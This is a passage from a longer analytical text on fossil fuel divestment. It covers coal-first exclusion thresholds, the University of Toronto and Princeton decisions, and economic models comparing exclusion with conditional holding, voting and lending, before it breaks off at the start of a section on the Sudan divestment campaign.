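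Coal is also easier to replace, at least in power stations. It supplied nearly 40 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2012 and none after the last plant closed in September 2024. *The 2024 Global Coal Exit List* (2024), a briefing from the German environmental organisation Urgewald, attributes the phase-out to a higher carbon price, emission limits, a fixed closing date and support for renewables. Cars, ships and aircraft had no comparable substitute for oil when universities began debating divestment.

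This part of the case is weaker in poorer countries. Coal generated 74 per cent of India's electricity in 2023, according to the same briefing, and Karney and colleagues quoted a former Indian environment minister who expected it to still supply half in 25 years, even with the most aggressive programme of alternatives. The case is also weaker for metallurgical coal, which steelmakers use and most coal-first rules do not cover. Urgewald tracks it separately in its *Met Coal Exit List 2026* (2026), which covers 145 parent companies that are expanding their mines.

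In May 2014, Stanford's trustees decided to stop investing directly in listed companies whose main business was mining coal for energy. They reasoned that coal was among the most carbon-intensive ways to generate energy and that other sources could readily replace it. Because the decision applied only to companies that mainly mined coal, a group that mined a lot of it but earned most of its money from copper and iron ore could stay in the portfolio.

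Excluding coal costs most investors little, since pure coal miners make up a tiny part of the stock market. The University of Toronto found in 2016 that it had no direct holdings in the seven companies its committee had named, five of them coal miners. Having so little to sell helps to persuade trustees but puts little pressure on anyone, as with the small Sudan sales.

Several coal-first policies also cover oil sands, or tar sands, from which companies extract a heavy oil called bitumen. FFI Solutions sells a list for this purpose, the Heavy Carbons, which ranks the top 100 owners of thermal coal and the top 20 owners of oil sands. The company's product page, *The Carbon Underground 200*, describes the list as "a bridge to full divestment" for many investors.

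The case for adding tar sands depends on which emissions one counts. The product page gives their emissions as three times those of conventionally produced oil, presumably for production alone. Urgewald's *Methodology*, for a database of oil and gas companies, counts all emissions from extraction to burning the fuel and puts the difference at up to 37 per cent. The difference is smaller because production accounts for only a small part of the total. Whole-industry campaigners complain that an investor who excludes tar sands but keeps ordinary oil has acted only on that small part.

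### Where investors draw the line on coal

Norway's oil fund made the best-known decision to exclude coal first in 2015, after a campaign in which Urgewald was prominent. The fund dropped companies that earned more than 30 per cent of their revenue from coal. Urgewald complained in 2024 that the fund had since shown no ambition to go further. That is a little unfair, because Norway added absolute limits on tonnes of coal and megawatts of coal power in 2019, but the revenue threshold is still 30 per cent.

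Other investors set lower limits. By 2024 the insurers AXA and Munich Re excluded companies that got more than 15 per cent of their revenue from coal, while Danske Bank, the Swedish bank Handelsbanken and the Norwegian pension company KLP used a limit of 5 per cent.

Many of them take their data from the Global Coal Exit List, which Urgewald launched in November 2017. AXA made it a key part of its climate strategy from the start, according to Sonnenseite's *Climate Summit Bonn*. As Urgewald (2025) set out the thresholds, a company goes on the list if any of the following is true:

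- it is developing new coal mines, coal power stations or other coal infrastructure;
- it mines at least 10 million tonnes of thermal coal a year;
- it has at least 5,000 megawatts of coal-fired capacity;
- it gets more than 10 per cent of its revenue, or of the power it generates, from coal.

Besides mines, the list covers railways, equipment makers and engineering contractors, whose coal revenue many commercial data firms leave out. It also includes private companies, whose loans a bank may want to check. The 2026 edition lists more than 1,500 parent companies, and 717 financial institutions use Urgewald's database, according to dpa-AFX's *Weltweiter Kohlekraft-Ausbau trotz Klimazielen* (2026). A coal-only list can therefore be several times longer than the one campaigners used to define the whole fossil fuel industry.

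### One miner under different rules

The choice of test can matter more than the threshold. A hypothetical mining group has revenue of $35 billion a year, mostly from copper and iron ore. It also sells 25 million tonnes of thermal coal a year at $100 a tonne, which brings in $2.5 billion, about 7 per cent of its revenue. It is extending one coal mine and has promised to cut its emissions from coal, including those from burning it, by 40 per cent by 2035.

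| Test | Limit | Result for the miner |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue share, Norway | 30 per cent | stays |
| Revenue share, AXA and Munich Re | 15 per cent | stays |
| Revenue share, Global Coal Exit List | 10 per cent | stays |
| Revenue share, KLP and Danske Bank | 5 per cent | goes |
| Tonnage, Norway | 20 million tonnes a year | candidate for exclusion |
| Tonnage, Global Coal Exit List | 10 million tonnes a year | goes |
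| Expansion, Global Coal Exit List | any new coal project | goes |
| Transition rating | emissions allowed under a climate target | depends on the target |

If the price of coal doubles, the miner's coal revenue rises to $5 billion out of $37.5 billion, or 13 per cent. That puts the company over the revenue test's 10 per cent limit even though it mines no more coal. Buying a copper company would bring it back under. A revenue share measures how much a company depends on coal, which is useful to an investor worried about financial risk, but it is a poor measure of how much coal the company puts on the market.

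Tonnage measures that directly, but large companies are more likely to fail a tonnage limit. The miner in the table would fail, while a company whose only business is mining 5 million tonnes of coal a year would pass. This is why Norway and Urgewald use both measures.

Glencore, a diversified Swiss mining and trading group, is one of the world's biggest coal exporters but earns most of its revenue from other things. Norway's fund dropped it in 2020, the year after the absolute limits came in.

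An expansion test is based on a company's plans, so a company can pass it by cancelling a project. This makes the test similar to conditional holding. A company can also pass while running its old mines at full capacity for another 30 years.

A transition rating is more demanding. The Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI), a group led by large investors, has a research centre at the London School of Economics that compares a company's planned emissions with what a climate target would allow its industry. For most industries the researchers use emissions per unit of output, so a steelmaker can improve by making steel more cleanly. Coal mining was the first exception. *Carbon Performance assessment of coal mining companies* (Dietz, Hastreiter and Cho, 2025) uses total emissions because a miner cannot make coal much cleaner, so reaching net zero means mining almost none. If the target required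 a 60 per cent cut by 2035, a miner that promised 40 per cent would fall short, even though its output was shrinking.

Rating each coal company on its merits leads to nearly the same result as excluding the industry, because the best coal miner is the one that is closing fastest.

Companies' promises to leave coal are also hard to rely on. Tata Power, an Indian utility, announced in 2024 that it would leave coal by 2045, so a fund that accepted any closing date could have kept it. Yet in April 2025 a company in which Tata Power owns a minority stake invited bids to expand a coal plant by 1,600 megawatts. In 2025 Urgewald counted 160 companies with closing dates for all their coal assets, of which 76 had dates early enough for the Paris Agreement. Urgewald's director, Heffa Schuecking, said in Carbon Pulse's 2022 report *Nearly half of world’s coal firms still seeking to expand* that most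 companies with an exit date planned to convert their plants to gas or sell them, and few planned to shut them.

### Toronto: two ways of judging companies one by one

In March 2014, students from Toronto350, a chapter of 350.org, petitioned the University of Toronto to sell its direct holdings in fossil fuel companies within five years. The president, Meric Gertler, appointed a committee under Bryan Karney, an environmental engineer. The committee reported in December 2015 and rejected both the petition and the status quo.

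The committee held that an institution that sells its shares in a company because of some behaviour is declaring that the behaviour should end altogether, so selling makes no sense if the institution only wants less of it. The university had sold its South African holdings and its tobacco shares on that principle, since apartheid had no redeeming elements and second-hand smoke does no one any good. The committee considered fossil fuels different because hospitals needed diesel generators for power cuts and developing countries needed cheap energy. It thought blanket divestment would be "unprincipled and inappropriate" as long as some fossil fuel use brought benefits that nothing else could provide.

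It proposed instead that the university sell its holdings in companies whose actions "blatantly disregard" the 1.5°C limit. These were companies that earned more than 10 per cent of their revenue from unconventional or aggressive extraction, such as mining bitumen in Canada or drilling in the Arctic; companies that earned more than 10 per cent from mining coal for power; Canadian and American utilities that earned more than 10 per cent from coal-fired plants; and companies that knowingly spread disinformation about climate science. Its examples included ConocoPhillips, for its Arctic plans; ExxonMobil, for allegedly funding disinformation; and Peabody Energy and four other coal miners. The university would repeat and publish the assessment every year, and could reconsider a company that was making substantial cuts.

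Limiting the utility test to North America fits the committee's principle, since a Canadian power company has alternatives that an Indian one may lack. The 10 per cent threshold is inconsistent with that principle, because if a behaviour deserves divestment only when it ought to disappear, the committee should also divest from a company that gets 9 per cent of its revenue from Arctic oil. The threshold is a practical convenience, and after allowing one, the committee could no longer object to blanket divestment solely on the ground that divestment must be all or nothing.

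The campaigners thought the proposal was too weak. They told the student newspaper, The Varsity (2015), that the proposal ignored companies that violated Indigenous peoples' right to consent to projects on their land. National Observer's *U of T losing $$ on fossil fuels* (2015) called the proposal "half measures". One campaigner, Amanda Harvey-Sánchez, urged the president to divest from all fossil fuels. Yet she later described the committee's recommendation as a major win for the campaign in *U of T Fossil Fuel Divestment Timeline* (2022).

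Gertler rejected the committee's recommendation in March 2016. In *Beyond Divestment*, Gertler (2016) praised the committee for judging companies individually, but proposed that the university's investment managers do this by considering environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors in every industry as part of their ordinary assessment of risk and return. The Varsity (2016) reported that he offered this "firm-by-firm" approach in place of blanket divestment, but the committee had not asked for blanket divestment.

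The two proposals would treat a tar sands producer that looked like a good investment differently. The committee's rule would have the university sell it because of what it did, while Gertler's would let the managers buy it unless its conduct made it a financial risk. Gertler expected such companies to prove poor investments when properly assessed, but he didn't require the managers to reach that conclusion. His reason was legal as much as economic. The university holds its pension and endowment money in trust, and a legal opinion had advised that the beneficiaries' financial interests come first. The committee had tried to answer this point by arguing that the companies were bad investments anyway, because climate policy could leave their reserves worthless. That made it easier for Gertler to keep the financial argument and drop the exclusion.

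He also had practical objections. The university would have had to invent its own definition of aggressive extraction, even though specialist firms already sold ESG ratings. With about $6.5 billion, it was too small to influence companies alone, so he wanted it to join investor coalitions and vote on shareholder resolutions about climate risk.

His main argument against singling out fossil fuel producers was that they accounted for only a quarter of Canada's greenhouse gas emissions, and that transport, buildings and manufacturing produced most of the rest. The figure weakens the campaigners' case less than it seems to, because it covers only what the producers emit themselves. Emissions from burning an oil company's petrol in a car count under transport, but burning that petrol was the harm the campaigners had in mind. The argument does work against the committee's tests for tar sands and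 Arctic drilling, which concern how a company gets its oil.

In October 2021 Gertler announced that the university would divest its endowment from fossil fuel companies after all.

### Princeton: a narrow rule and a broad one

Princeton also received an early proposal to sell its holdings in coal companies first and the rest of the industry later. More than seven years passed before it acted, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Trustees Vote to Divest and Dissociate from Fossil Fuel Companies*. In May 2021 the trustees decided to "dissociate" from companies in thermal coal and tar sands and from companies that spread climate disinformation. Dissociation goes further than divestment because it also ends other business ties, including research funding.

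Princeton's targets resembled Toronto's, but the university left the details to specialists. *New Report Details Proposed Criteria For Fossil-Fuel Dissociation* (Bonette, 2022) describes the criteria proposed by a panel of eight professors from the natural sciences, engineering and the social sciences, including a scorecard for disinformation. In September 2022 the trustees voted to dissociate from 90 companies, using numerical criteria based on the panel's advice, according to the university's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2022). All 90 were active in coal or tar sands. The trustees decided that no company met the "exceedingly high" bar for disinformation.

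That is a warning for anyone who wants to divest over conduct. The carbon in coal and tar sands can be measured, but proving that a company knowingly misled the public requires evidence of what its managers knew and intended. Toronto's committee had been willing to name ExxonMobil based on allegations. Princeton also listed ExxonMobil, but for being active in coal or tar sands. The two institutions would have given the company different reasons for selling its shares and different conditions for investing again.

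The list also shows how much of the industry a narrow rule can reach. According to Chief Investment Officer's *Princeton to ‘Dissociate’ Fossil Fuel Investments*, the list included Glencore, the French oil company TotalEnergies and the American utility Dominion Energy. None of the three would have met Stanford's test, which covered only companies whose main business was coal mining.

Princeton judged companies on their current and planned activities, not their past ones, and a company in coal or tar sands could win an exemption by proving that it met a rigorous standard for greenhouse gas emissions, according to ESG Today's *Princeton’s $38 Billion Endowment to Exit Holdings in Fossil Fuel Companies*. The rule therefore excluded two parts of the industry but let Princeton hold companies in them that met the standard. In Toronto, a company that was cutting back would only have been reconsidered.

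Alongside the trustees' decision, Princeton's investment company, Princo, chose to sell its holdings in every publicly traded fossil fuel company. So for nearly four years the university had a narrow rule set by the trustees and a broad one its fund managers had adopted voluntarily.

### Does coal first let oil and gas off?

Campaigners for full divestment fear that an investor who publicly rejects coal implies that oil and gas are acceptable. The Toronto committee came close to saying this when it called some fossil fuel use indispensable. A coal-only rule can also favour gas. Urgewald reports that over half of the 76 companies with timely closing dates for coal plan to replace it with gas or biomass, and an investor concerned only with coal would count all of them as successes.

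Supporters of excluding coal first reply that investors can learn how to build and run an exclusion on an easy case, then extend it. Urgewald likewise started with data on coal companies and later added oil and gas. Its Global Oil & Gas Exit List covers companies that produce at least 20 million barrels of oil equivalent a year, spend at least $10 million a year on exploration, or are developing at least 100 kilometres of pipeline, among other tests. It also gives the share of each company's production that comes from fracking, tar sands and the Arctic, so investors can use it to exclude nearly all large producers or only some of them.

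Investors who exclude coal do not always go on to exclude oil and gas. In 2019 Norway's government and parliament decided that the country's fund should sell its shares in companies that only explore for and produce oil and gas. However, their aim was to reduce the country's exposure to the oil price, and the fund kept integrated companies such as Shell and BP. Some banks have even loosened their restrictions on coal lending. Bank of America and Bank of Montreal dropped theirs in 2023, and Santander weakened its own in 2025. The University of Toronto did reach full divestment, but its president had refused the intermediate step.

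Partial divestment is not always easier to win than full divestment. Swarthmore's board considered both in 2015, after a 32-day sit-in, and refused both. Students and faculty later proposed partial divestment as a compromise, but the college said its decision stood, according to WHYY's *Swarthmore College students launch new sit-in for divestment*. The campaign website Swat Divest reports that the college's policy since 1991, after it sold its South African holdings, has been to choose investments for financial return alone. Trustees who refuse to sell any investment for moral reasons have no reason to prefer excluding a few companies over excluding a whole industry.

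Princeton's experience gives some support to both sides. In June 2026 Princo's president, Vincent Tuohey, ended the voluntary exclusion of oil and gas companies but kept the trustees' exclusion of coal and tar sands. In Princo's *Update on Net-Zero Endowment Goal* (2026), he wrote that the endowment needed more flexibility at a time of financial strain, and that large energy companies would necessarily play a significant role in the move to clean energy. The narrow rule outlasted the broad one, as its defenders would expect, though it also had the trustees' backing. Campaigners could answer that the university had moved from the narrow rule to full divestment and then reversed that step.

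Tuohey also quoted Princeton's president, Christopher Eisgruber, who wrote in 2022 that when the university sells shares, "somebody else is buying those shares". If that is a reason to hold oil companies, it is equally a reason to hold the coal companies that Princeton still excludes.

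## Rewarding the better firm or starving the industry: what finance theory says

Princeton's president was right that somebody else buys the shares when a university sells, but the buyer may pay less for them. Economists have modelled how a lower price affects the company's growth and its manager's decisions. Some of their results support conditional holding, some support exclusion, and others support a different approach.

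### One company, one manager and one large investor

Edmans and colleagues compare the two strategies most directly, in a model they have revised several times since 2022. In the November 2024 version, a company in a harmful industry has a manager who cares about its share price and its long-run value. A large responsible investor cares about its trading profits and the harm the company does. The other investors are small, care only about money and dislike risk.

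The responsible investor moves first, announcing how much of the company it will hold if the manager takes a corrective action and how much if he does not. The manager then decides whether to act. If the company makes alcohol, he might weaken its drinks and advertise less to young people. The action reduces the harm without ending it, and it costs the company money, since otherwise he would take it unprompted. Next, the company issues new shares to pay for an expansion, and investors trade. Finally, the company earns its profits and causes harm, which grows with the size of the business.

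The share price, in slightly simplified notation, is

p = (V − C − (1 − s) × D) / N

where V is the expected value of the existing business, C is the cost of reform (zero if the manager does nothing), and s is the fraction of the company that the responsible investor holds. D is the discount the other investors would demand for bearing all of the company's risk, and N adjusts for the new shares and the investment they pay for.

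Under exclusion, s is zero whatever the manager does. The other investors must hold the whole company, so the full discount applies, the new shares raise as little money as possible, and the company expands less. But reform would only lower the price further, by adding C, so the manager has no reason to try. In their 2023 version, the economists compared exclusion to a flat salary, which is cheap for an employer but gives the employee no incentive.

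Under conditional holding, responsible investors hold more of the company if its manager reforms. Other investors then bear less risk, so the share price rises, which rewards the manager. The higher price also lets the company raise more money and build a larger harmful business than it would have under exclusion.

### How large a reform is worth paying for

Suppose a company does 100 units of harm a year. If an investor excludes it, the company shrinks by 5 per cent and harm falls to 95. If the investor instead holds the shares in return for a reform that cuts harm per unit of output by 30 per cent, the company grows by 5 per cent and harm falls to 100 × 1.05 × 0.70 = 73.5. If the manager refuses the offer, the investor stays out and harm is again 95.

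Conditional holding therefore looks much better, but only because the reform is large. The two strategies do equally well when

1.05 × (1 − k) = 0.95

where k is the cut in harm per unit. The solution is k = 1 − 0.95/1.05, or about 9.5 per cent. An investor who accepted a 5 per cent cut would end up with 99.75 units of harm, which is worse than exclusion.

The break-even point also depends on how much the investor's money affects the company's size. If exclusion shrank the company by 20 per cent and holding it led to 20 per cent growth, the reform would have to cut harm by a third to match exclusion. A 30 per cent cut would leave 84 units of harm, against 80 under exclusion. Edmans and colleagues find that the relationship can reverse when a company is raising a lot of money, because the reform then applies to so much new business.

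They suggest excluding makers of controversial weapons, whose harm is hard to reduce, and holding fossil fuel companies that reform, since those can develop clean energy. They cite research showing that the fossil fuel industry produces more green patents than nearly any other. That reasoning suits an oil company with a large engineering department but fits a coal miner poorly. Company A, the polluter among the pension fund's five coal companies, could stop poisoning the river entirely, but this would do nothing about the carbon in its coal. An investor worried about the climate would be rewarding A with money to dig more coal. The investor has to decide which harm it wants to reduce before it can tell whether a reform passes the break-even point.

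### What the manager needs in return

The reform must also be worth its cost to the manager. In the 2024 model he accepts if

s ≥ C / (D × (w + (1 − w) × z))

where w is the weight he puts on the share price as opposed to long-run value. The term z, between 0 and 1, measures how far a higher share price helps long-run value by letting the company expand on better terms.

Suppose a company's existing business is worth $100 million before a risk discount of $20 million, and a reform would cost $5 million. If the manager cares only about the share price, the investor must promise to hold 25 per cent of the company to persuade him to reform, because other investors would then bear a quarter less risk, which cuts the discount by $5 million. If he cares equally about the share price and long-run value, the figure is about 40 per cent, assuming one new share for every four existing ones and a return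 of $1.20 on each dollar raised. If he cares only about long-run value, the figure is more than 100 per cent, so no promise would be enough. Short-sighted managers, whom shareholders usually complain about, are therefore the easiest to influence this way.

The required stakes are very large, and speculators would make them larger. Edmans and colleagues add to their model a trader who cares only about profit and is big enough to move the price. This trader buys half of the shares the responsible investor leaves, which halves the investor's effect on the price, so the 25 per cent stake would have to be 50 per cent. Exclusion loses even more of its effect because it leaves the trader more shares to buy.

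A low share price may not even punish a company's managers. Davies and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*, point out that many managers receive a fixed dollar amount of shares. A manager who is due $1 million of shares gets 10,000 of them at $100 but about 10,500 at $95. If divestment has lowered the price without affecting the company's earnings, the extra shares bring him more dividends.

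An investor may also have mixed reasons for choosing conditional holding. In the 2024 model, the investor earns a profit by bearing risk for others, and the more it cares about that profit, the weaker the reform it will usually accept. It may then hold a company that it would exclude if it cared only about harm. A fund manager who recommends conditional holding may be right, but the recommendation is also good for the fund's returns.

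### A promise the investor may not keep

Both early versions of the paper leaned towards conditional holding. The 2022 abstract presented it as potentially more effective than blanket exclusion, and the 2023 version set out when it would reduce harm more. The 2023 version's main model assumed an investor who cared only about reducing harm and could commit to future trades. The current abstract starts from an investor who cannot make that commitment, and its conclusions are much less encouraging.

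Once the manager has reformed the company, he has spent the money and cannot undo the reform. Buying shares then only helps the company expand, so an investor who cares solely about harm will break its promise. The manager can foresee this, so he doesn't reform.

The problem goes away if the investor cares somewhat about profit, because they then want to own shares anyway and prefer those of a cleaner company. It returns if they care too much about profit, because they will buy plenty of shares whether or not the company reforms. The table uses the 2024 equations to show how narrow the range between these two cases is. It assumes, as in the example above, a reform that cuts harm by 60 per cent and a manager who needs a reward of 25 percentage points. The first column compares the harm from buying the first share of the unreformed company with the profit on that share, both as valued by the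 investor.

| Harm relative to profit | Stake without reform | Stake after reform | Reward for reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 per cent | 40 per cent | 15 points |
| 1 | none | 30 per cent | 30 points |
| 2 | none | 10 per cent | 10 points |

Only the investor in the middle row gets the reform. The investor in the last row achieves less despite caring more about harm. At values of 2.5 or above, the investor buys nothing in either case, which amounts to exclusion.

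The reform also has to be large. Without a binding promise, no investor will give a reward bigger than half the percentage by which the reform cuts harm. For the 30 per cent cut in the earlier example, the reward is at most 15 points, so this manager would refuse the reform whatever the investor's motives. Only an investor who can make a binding promise can reduce harm from 100 to 73.5.

A fund can partly bind itself by publishing a mandate, because clients may leave or regulators may act if it breaks the rules. Britain's financial regulator has a "Sustainability Improvers" label for funds whose holdings are not yet sustainable but could become so. According to *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?* (Powell, 2026), such a fund must invest at least 70 per cent of its assets in line with its objective, measure them against an absolute standard, and have a plan for companies that make too little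 progress. But funds can change their holdings just before they report them. Edmans and colleagues suggest that a fund may find it easier to commit to exclusion, through a firm-wide ban, than to a conditional strategy. This may partly explain why exclusion is popular.

The Sudan laws required investors to sell their shares in listed companies, but not to buy them back if the companies reformed. In Kansas, a company that reformed was guaranteed only removal from the list.

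Other research also points to the value of a binding promise. According to the University of Rochester, Kopytov finds that responsible investors can encourage polluters to delay cleaning up. An owner can sell a polluting company to an ordinary financial investor, who will later sell it to responsible investors at a higher price. The expected resale makes the company valuable before anyone has cleaned it up. Kopytov proposes that responsible investors publicly commit to paying a premium for companies that have already reformed.

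### Why more disclosure can backfire

Investors who want to reward reform usually ask companies to disclose more, and Edmans and colleagues agreed with them in 2023 and 2024. If the investor can see only an imperfect rating, the manager may reform and get no credit, or do nothing and get the reward, so the investor must offer a larger reward. In the 2024 version, a rating that is right with probability t multiplies the necessary reward by 1/(2t − 1). A rating that is right 90 per cent of the time raises the reward by a quarter, one that is right 75 per cent of the time doubles it, and one that is right only half the time makes conditional holding useless.

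According to the current abstract, greater disclosure can also weaken the incentive to reform, because share prices then reflect more of what reform costs. The 2024 equations show how this can be true alongside the earlier, apparently contradictory result. If other investors cannot tell for certain whether the company has reformed, they price its shares according to what they expect it to do, so the price does not fall by the amount a manager spends on reform. If everyone can see the reform, the price falls at once.

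For the manager who cares equally about the share price and long-run value, the necessary stake is about 31 per cent if the rating is right 75 per cent of the time. It falls to 19 per cent if the rating is right 90 per cent of the time, but jumps to 40 per cent if everyone can see the reform. The size of the jump depends on the strong assumption that other investors ignore even a very good rating when they value the company. Real investors would probably give the rating some weight, so the change should be more gradual.

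Investors still have reason to ask for evidence, because a manager who expects no one to check can announce a reform without carrying it out. But an investor who demands full disclosure of an expensive reform may also have to offer a larger reward.

### How far a sale moves the cost of capital

So far the model has assumed that one investor is large enough to move the price. Berk and van Binsbergen found that actual divestment hardly moves it. According to Powell, they estimate that divestment raises the target companies' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points.

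The estimate is so low for two reasons. First, investors who refuse to hold the companies control only about 2 per cent of wealth, so other investors need to buy few extra shares. Second, the shares of clean and dirty companies tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.93. An ordinary investor can therefore swap clean shares for dirty ones with little extra risk, and will do so for a tiny discount. The cost of capital would rise by a full percentage point only if 84 per cent of investors refused the shares.

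A's planned coal pit would cost $100 million and be worth $102 million. An extra 0.44 basis points would reduce that value by only about $45,000, so A would still dig the pit.

Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for an effect on share prices when companies joined or left a socially responsible index, and could not detect one. But they acknowledge that if the true effect is as small as they calculate, a test like theirs has close to a 50 per cent chance of getting the direction of the effect wrong. Edmans and colleagues add that the test measured what happens when responsible investors favour a company, which may differ from what happens when they refuse to own one.

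Zerbib found in 2022 that exclusion adds 2.79 percentage points a year to the return on excluded shares, more than 600 times the figure from Berk and van Binsbergen. At that rate, A's pit would be worth about $80 million and A would abandon it. But an earlier study by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan found that the campaign against South Africa had a negligible effect on company valuations.

These estimates depend heavily on the share of wealth that stays out, which is hard to measure. Edmans and colleagues count 1,600 asset owners, with $40 trillion between them, that have committed to divest from fossil fuels. That total doesn't show that much more than 2 per cent of wealth stays out, because it includes everything those institutions own, and many of them exclude only coal. The low estimate seems closer to the truth for an ordinary listed company with many possible buyers, but it is less convincing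 for a company that depends on a few lenders. Green and Vallée, also cited by Edmans and colleagues, found that coal companies shrank when their banks adopted divestment policies, because other lenders only partly replaced the money.

### Whether expensive capital makes companies dirtier

Even if divestment raises the cost of capital, it may increase pollution. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) measured "impact elasticity", the change in a company's environmental impact when its cost of capital changes. They found that high-emission companies pollute more when capital becomes more expensive, while low-emission companies barely respond when it becomes cheaper.

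Cleaner equipment usually costs money now and pays off later. Suppose a cement maker can install a more efficient kiln for $10 million and save $1.05 million a year indefinitely. Those savings are worth $10.5 million at a 10 per cent cost of capital, so the company should buy the kiln. At 11 per cent they are worth about $9.5 million, and it should keep the old one.

The same arithmetic explains why A didn't dig its new pit in the example at the start. Expensive capital discourages both clean and dirty investments, so its effect on harm depends on which kind the company gives up. Edmans and colleagues assume that a harmful company uses new money to expand its harmful business. Hartzmark and Shue's data suggest that companies short of money also spend less on being clean.

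Those data cover American listed companies from 2002 to 2020. Powell reports that a rise of one percentage point in a high-emission company's cost of capital was associated with 6.2 more tonnes of emissions per million dollars of sales. High-emission companies emit on average 257 times as much per dollar of sales as those in the cleanest group. A small percentage change in emissions at a cement maker therefore matters more than a large one at an insurer, and investors who look only at percentage cuts will reward the wrong company.

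Hartzmark and Shue then compared two strategies using imaginary high-emission and low-emission companies, each with $35 billion of sales. Both strategies opened a gap of one percentage point between the two companies' costs of capital. Total emissions rose by 83,720 tonnes when the companies were in different industries, as when an investor leaves cement for software, but fell by 18,326 tonnes when they were rivals in one industry. The results differ because a dirtier cement maker whose costs rise loses sales to cleaner rivals, whereas builders cannot replace cement with software. Raising the whole cement industry's cost of capital therefore hardly reduces cement sales.

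This is an argument against excluding a whole industry, but the effects are small. The dirty company in the example emits 1,309 tonnes per million dollars of sales, or about 46 million tonnes in total. The increase is under 0.2 per cent of that total and the decrease about 0.04 per cent. Modest changes in the assumptions could presumably reverse either result. The argument is also weaker for coal in countries where its customers, the power companies, can switch to gas, wind or solar.

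If Berk and van Binsbergen are right that divestment raises the cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points, Hartzmark and Shue's estimate implies that emissions would rise by about 0.03 tonnes per million dollars of sales, from a base of 1,309. Divestment would then be too weak to do either harm or good.

A company can be cleaner than its rivals without having reformed, so holding the cleaner companies in each industry also differs slightly from conditional holding. Edmans and colleagues say that if their model had several companies, the best in class would be those that had reduced their harm the most, whatever their current level of harm. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026) similarly concludes that favouring some companies over others can be constructive when investors aim for each company to improve.

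### Voting and lending instead of selling

Berk and van Binsbergen advise responsible investors to buy shares and vote. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020), in *Exit vs. Voice*, worked out when voting is better than divesting. If most investors are socially responsible, voting leads companies to do what is best for society, while divestment does not. If most are purely selfish, divestment works better, though it still generally falls short of what is best for society.

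Voting is powerful in their model because even a slightly responsible shareholder will vote for a worthwhile reform. Suppose treating A's waste would cost the company $5 million and save the villagers $20 million. A fund with 1 per cent of the shares would pay $50,000 of the cost. The villagers would gain $20 million and the other shareholders would lose $4.95 million, so other people would be about $15 million better off. If the fund values other people's money at one cent in the dollar, that gain is worth about $150,000 to it, so it votes yes. A majority of such shareholders can impose the reform. If they sell instead, each must give up a profitable investment, selfish investors buy some of the shares, and the company may carry on as before.

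The conclusion depends on shareholders having a binding vote on whether the company is clean or dirty. Edmans and colleagues object that no such vote exists, and managers can ignore many of the resolutions shareholders pass. Winning such a vote would also take a majority, which no responsible investor can bring about alone.

Oehmke and Opp's *Socially Responsible Investment* (2024) considers a company that is short of money. Lenders who care only about profit will lend more for dirty production because it earns more money to repay them. An entrepreneur may therefore choose the dirty method even if she cares somewhat about the harm.

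Suppose a dirty plant and a clean one each cost $100 million. Ordinary lenders expect to recover $90 million from the dirty plant and $80 million from the clean one, and will lend no more than that. An entrepreneur with $12 million of her own can build only the dirty plant, because she is $8 million short for the clean one. A responsible fund could supply the missing $8 million by buying a bond that requires the clean method and accepting a loss on it. That is a good use of its money if the clean plant avoids more than $8 million of harm. If the fund refused to lend to the industry at all, the entrepreneur would build the dirty plant.

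This is the strongest kind of conditional holding, since the company receives the money directly and the condition is in the contract. It works only if the fund knows in advance what the company should do and can write that into the contract. Oehmke and Opp also assume that ordinary lenders have unlimited money, so exclusion cannot have any benefit in their model. Edmans and colleagues designed their model to give exclusion a fair chance, but argued in 2023 that their results also apply to banks and venture capitalists who provide new money.

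Investors may be unwilling to pay for any of these strategies if they can leave the cost to someone else. Dasgupta, Jenter and colleagues (2026), in *Are Socially Responsible Funds Viable?*, find that small investors will not support a fund that spends money on reforming dirty companies, because they would get the cleaner air whether or not they invested. They may support a fund that excludes such companies if they dislike owning them. Over time, though, exclusion can make reforming funds viable by lowering the price of dirty companies, which a reforming fund can then buy and clean up at a profit.

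### What the results depend on

Most of these arguments depend on three assumptions. The first is that investors can tell a real reform from an apparent one. Powell describes a study by Duchin, Gao and Xu of 888 deals in which American companies sold polluting plants between 2000 and 2020. Pollution at the plants did not detectably fall, but the sellers' environmental ratings rose sharply. An investor who relied on those ratings would have rewarded companies for transferring pollution to another owner. Excluding a whole industry avoids this problem because the investor needs to know only what business a company is in.

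The second assumption is that harm rises and falls with the size of the company. This is roughly true of carbon from a coal mine, but less true of a mine whose waste dam might burst, since a company that is 5 per cent smaller may have the same dam. Exclusion would achieve very little in that case, and even a modest repair to the dam could reduce harm more.

The model by Edmans and colleagues has only one company, but total harm also depends on what rivals do. If equally dirty rivals replaced all the output the excluded company cut, total harm in the first example would stay at 100 instead of falling to 95. If the reformed company grew only by taking sales from those rivals, they would do 5 units less harm, and the total under conditional holding would be 68.5 instead of 73.5. Under these two assumptions, the break-even cut drops from 9.5 per cent to zero, so any real reform reduces harm more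 than excluding that one company. Excluding the whole industry limits this replacement because the rivals face the same pressure, but privately owned or state-owned companies may still make up for the lost output.

The third assumption is that enough investors act together. Landier and Lovo, whose work Edmans and colleagues discuss, find that exclusion has no effect on harm unless the responsible fund is very large. Conditional holding also needs enough money behind it, and the investors must agree on what to ask for. Suppose responsible funds could together hold 30 per cent of the company whose manager needs a reward of 25 per cent. If funds with a third of that money exclude the whole industry, they will not buy the shares even if he reforms. The other funds can offer him only 20 per cent, so he will refuse to reform.

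## What happened to the companies and industries that were targeted

The Task Force had nine successes by January 2008 and more than a dozen by the time its director, Adam Sterling, wrote about the campaign in African Arguments. But American states sold or froze shares in 67 companies between 2006 and January 2010, according to *Sudan Divestment* (2010), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Some states were acting over terrorism as well as Darfur, but most of these companies cannot have been among the campaign's successes.

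### Which companies moved

The campaign's count of successes includes both companies that left Sudan and companies that only promised to behave better. Eric Reeves said in Ethical Corporation's *Divestment Campaigns* (2006) that the central purpose must be to force complicit companies to suspend all business with Khartoum until the genocide ended. Siemens met that standard for a while. AP's *Siemens to Pull Business Out of Sudan* (2007) reported the company's January 2007 announcement that it would leave by midsummer because of the humanitarian conditions. La Mancha kept its mine open, so it was a success only by Sterling's standard, which seldom required companies to leave.

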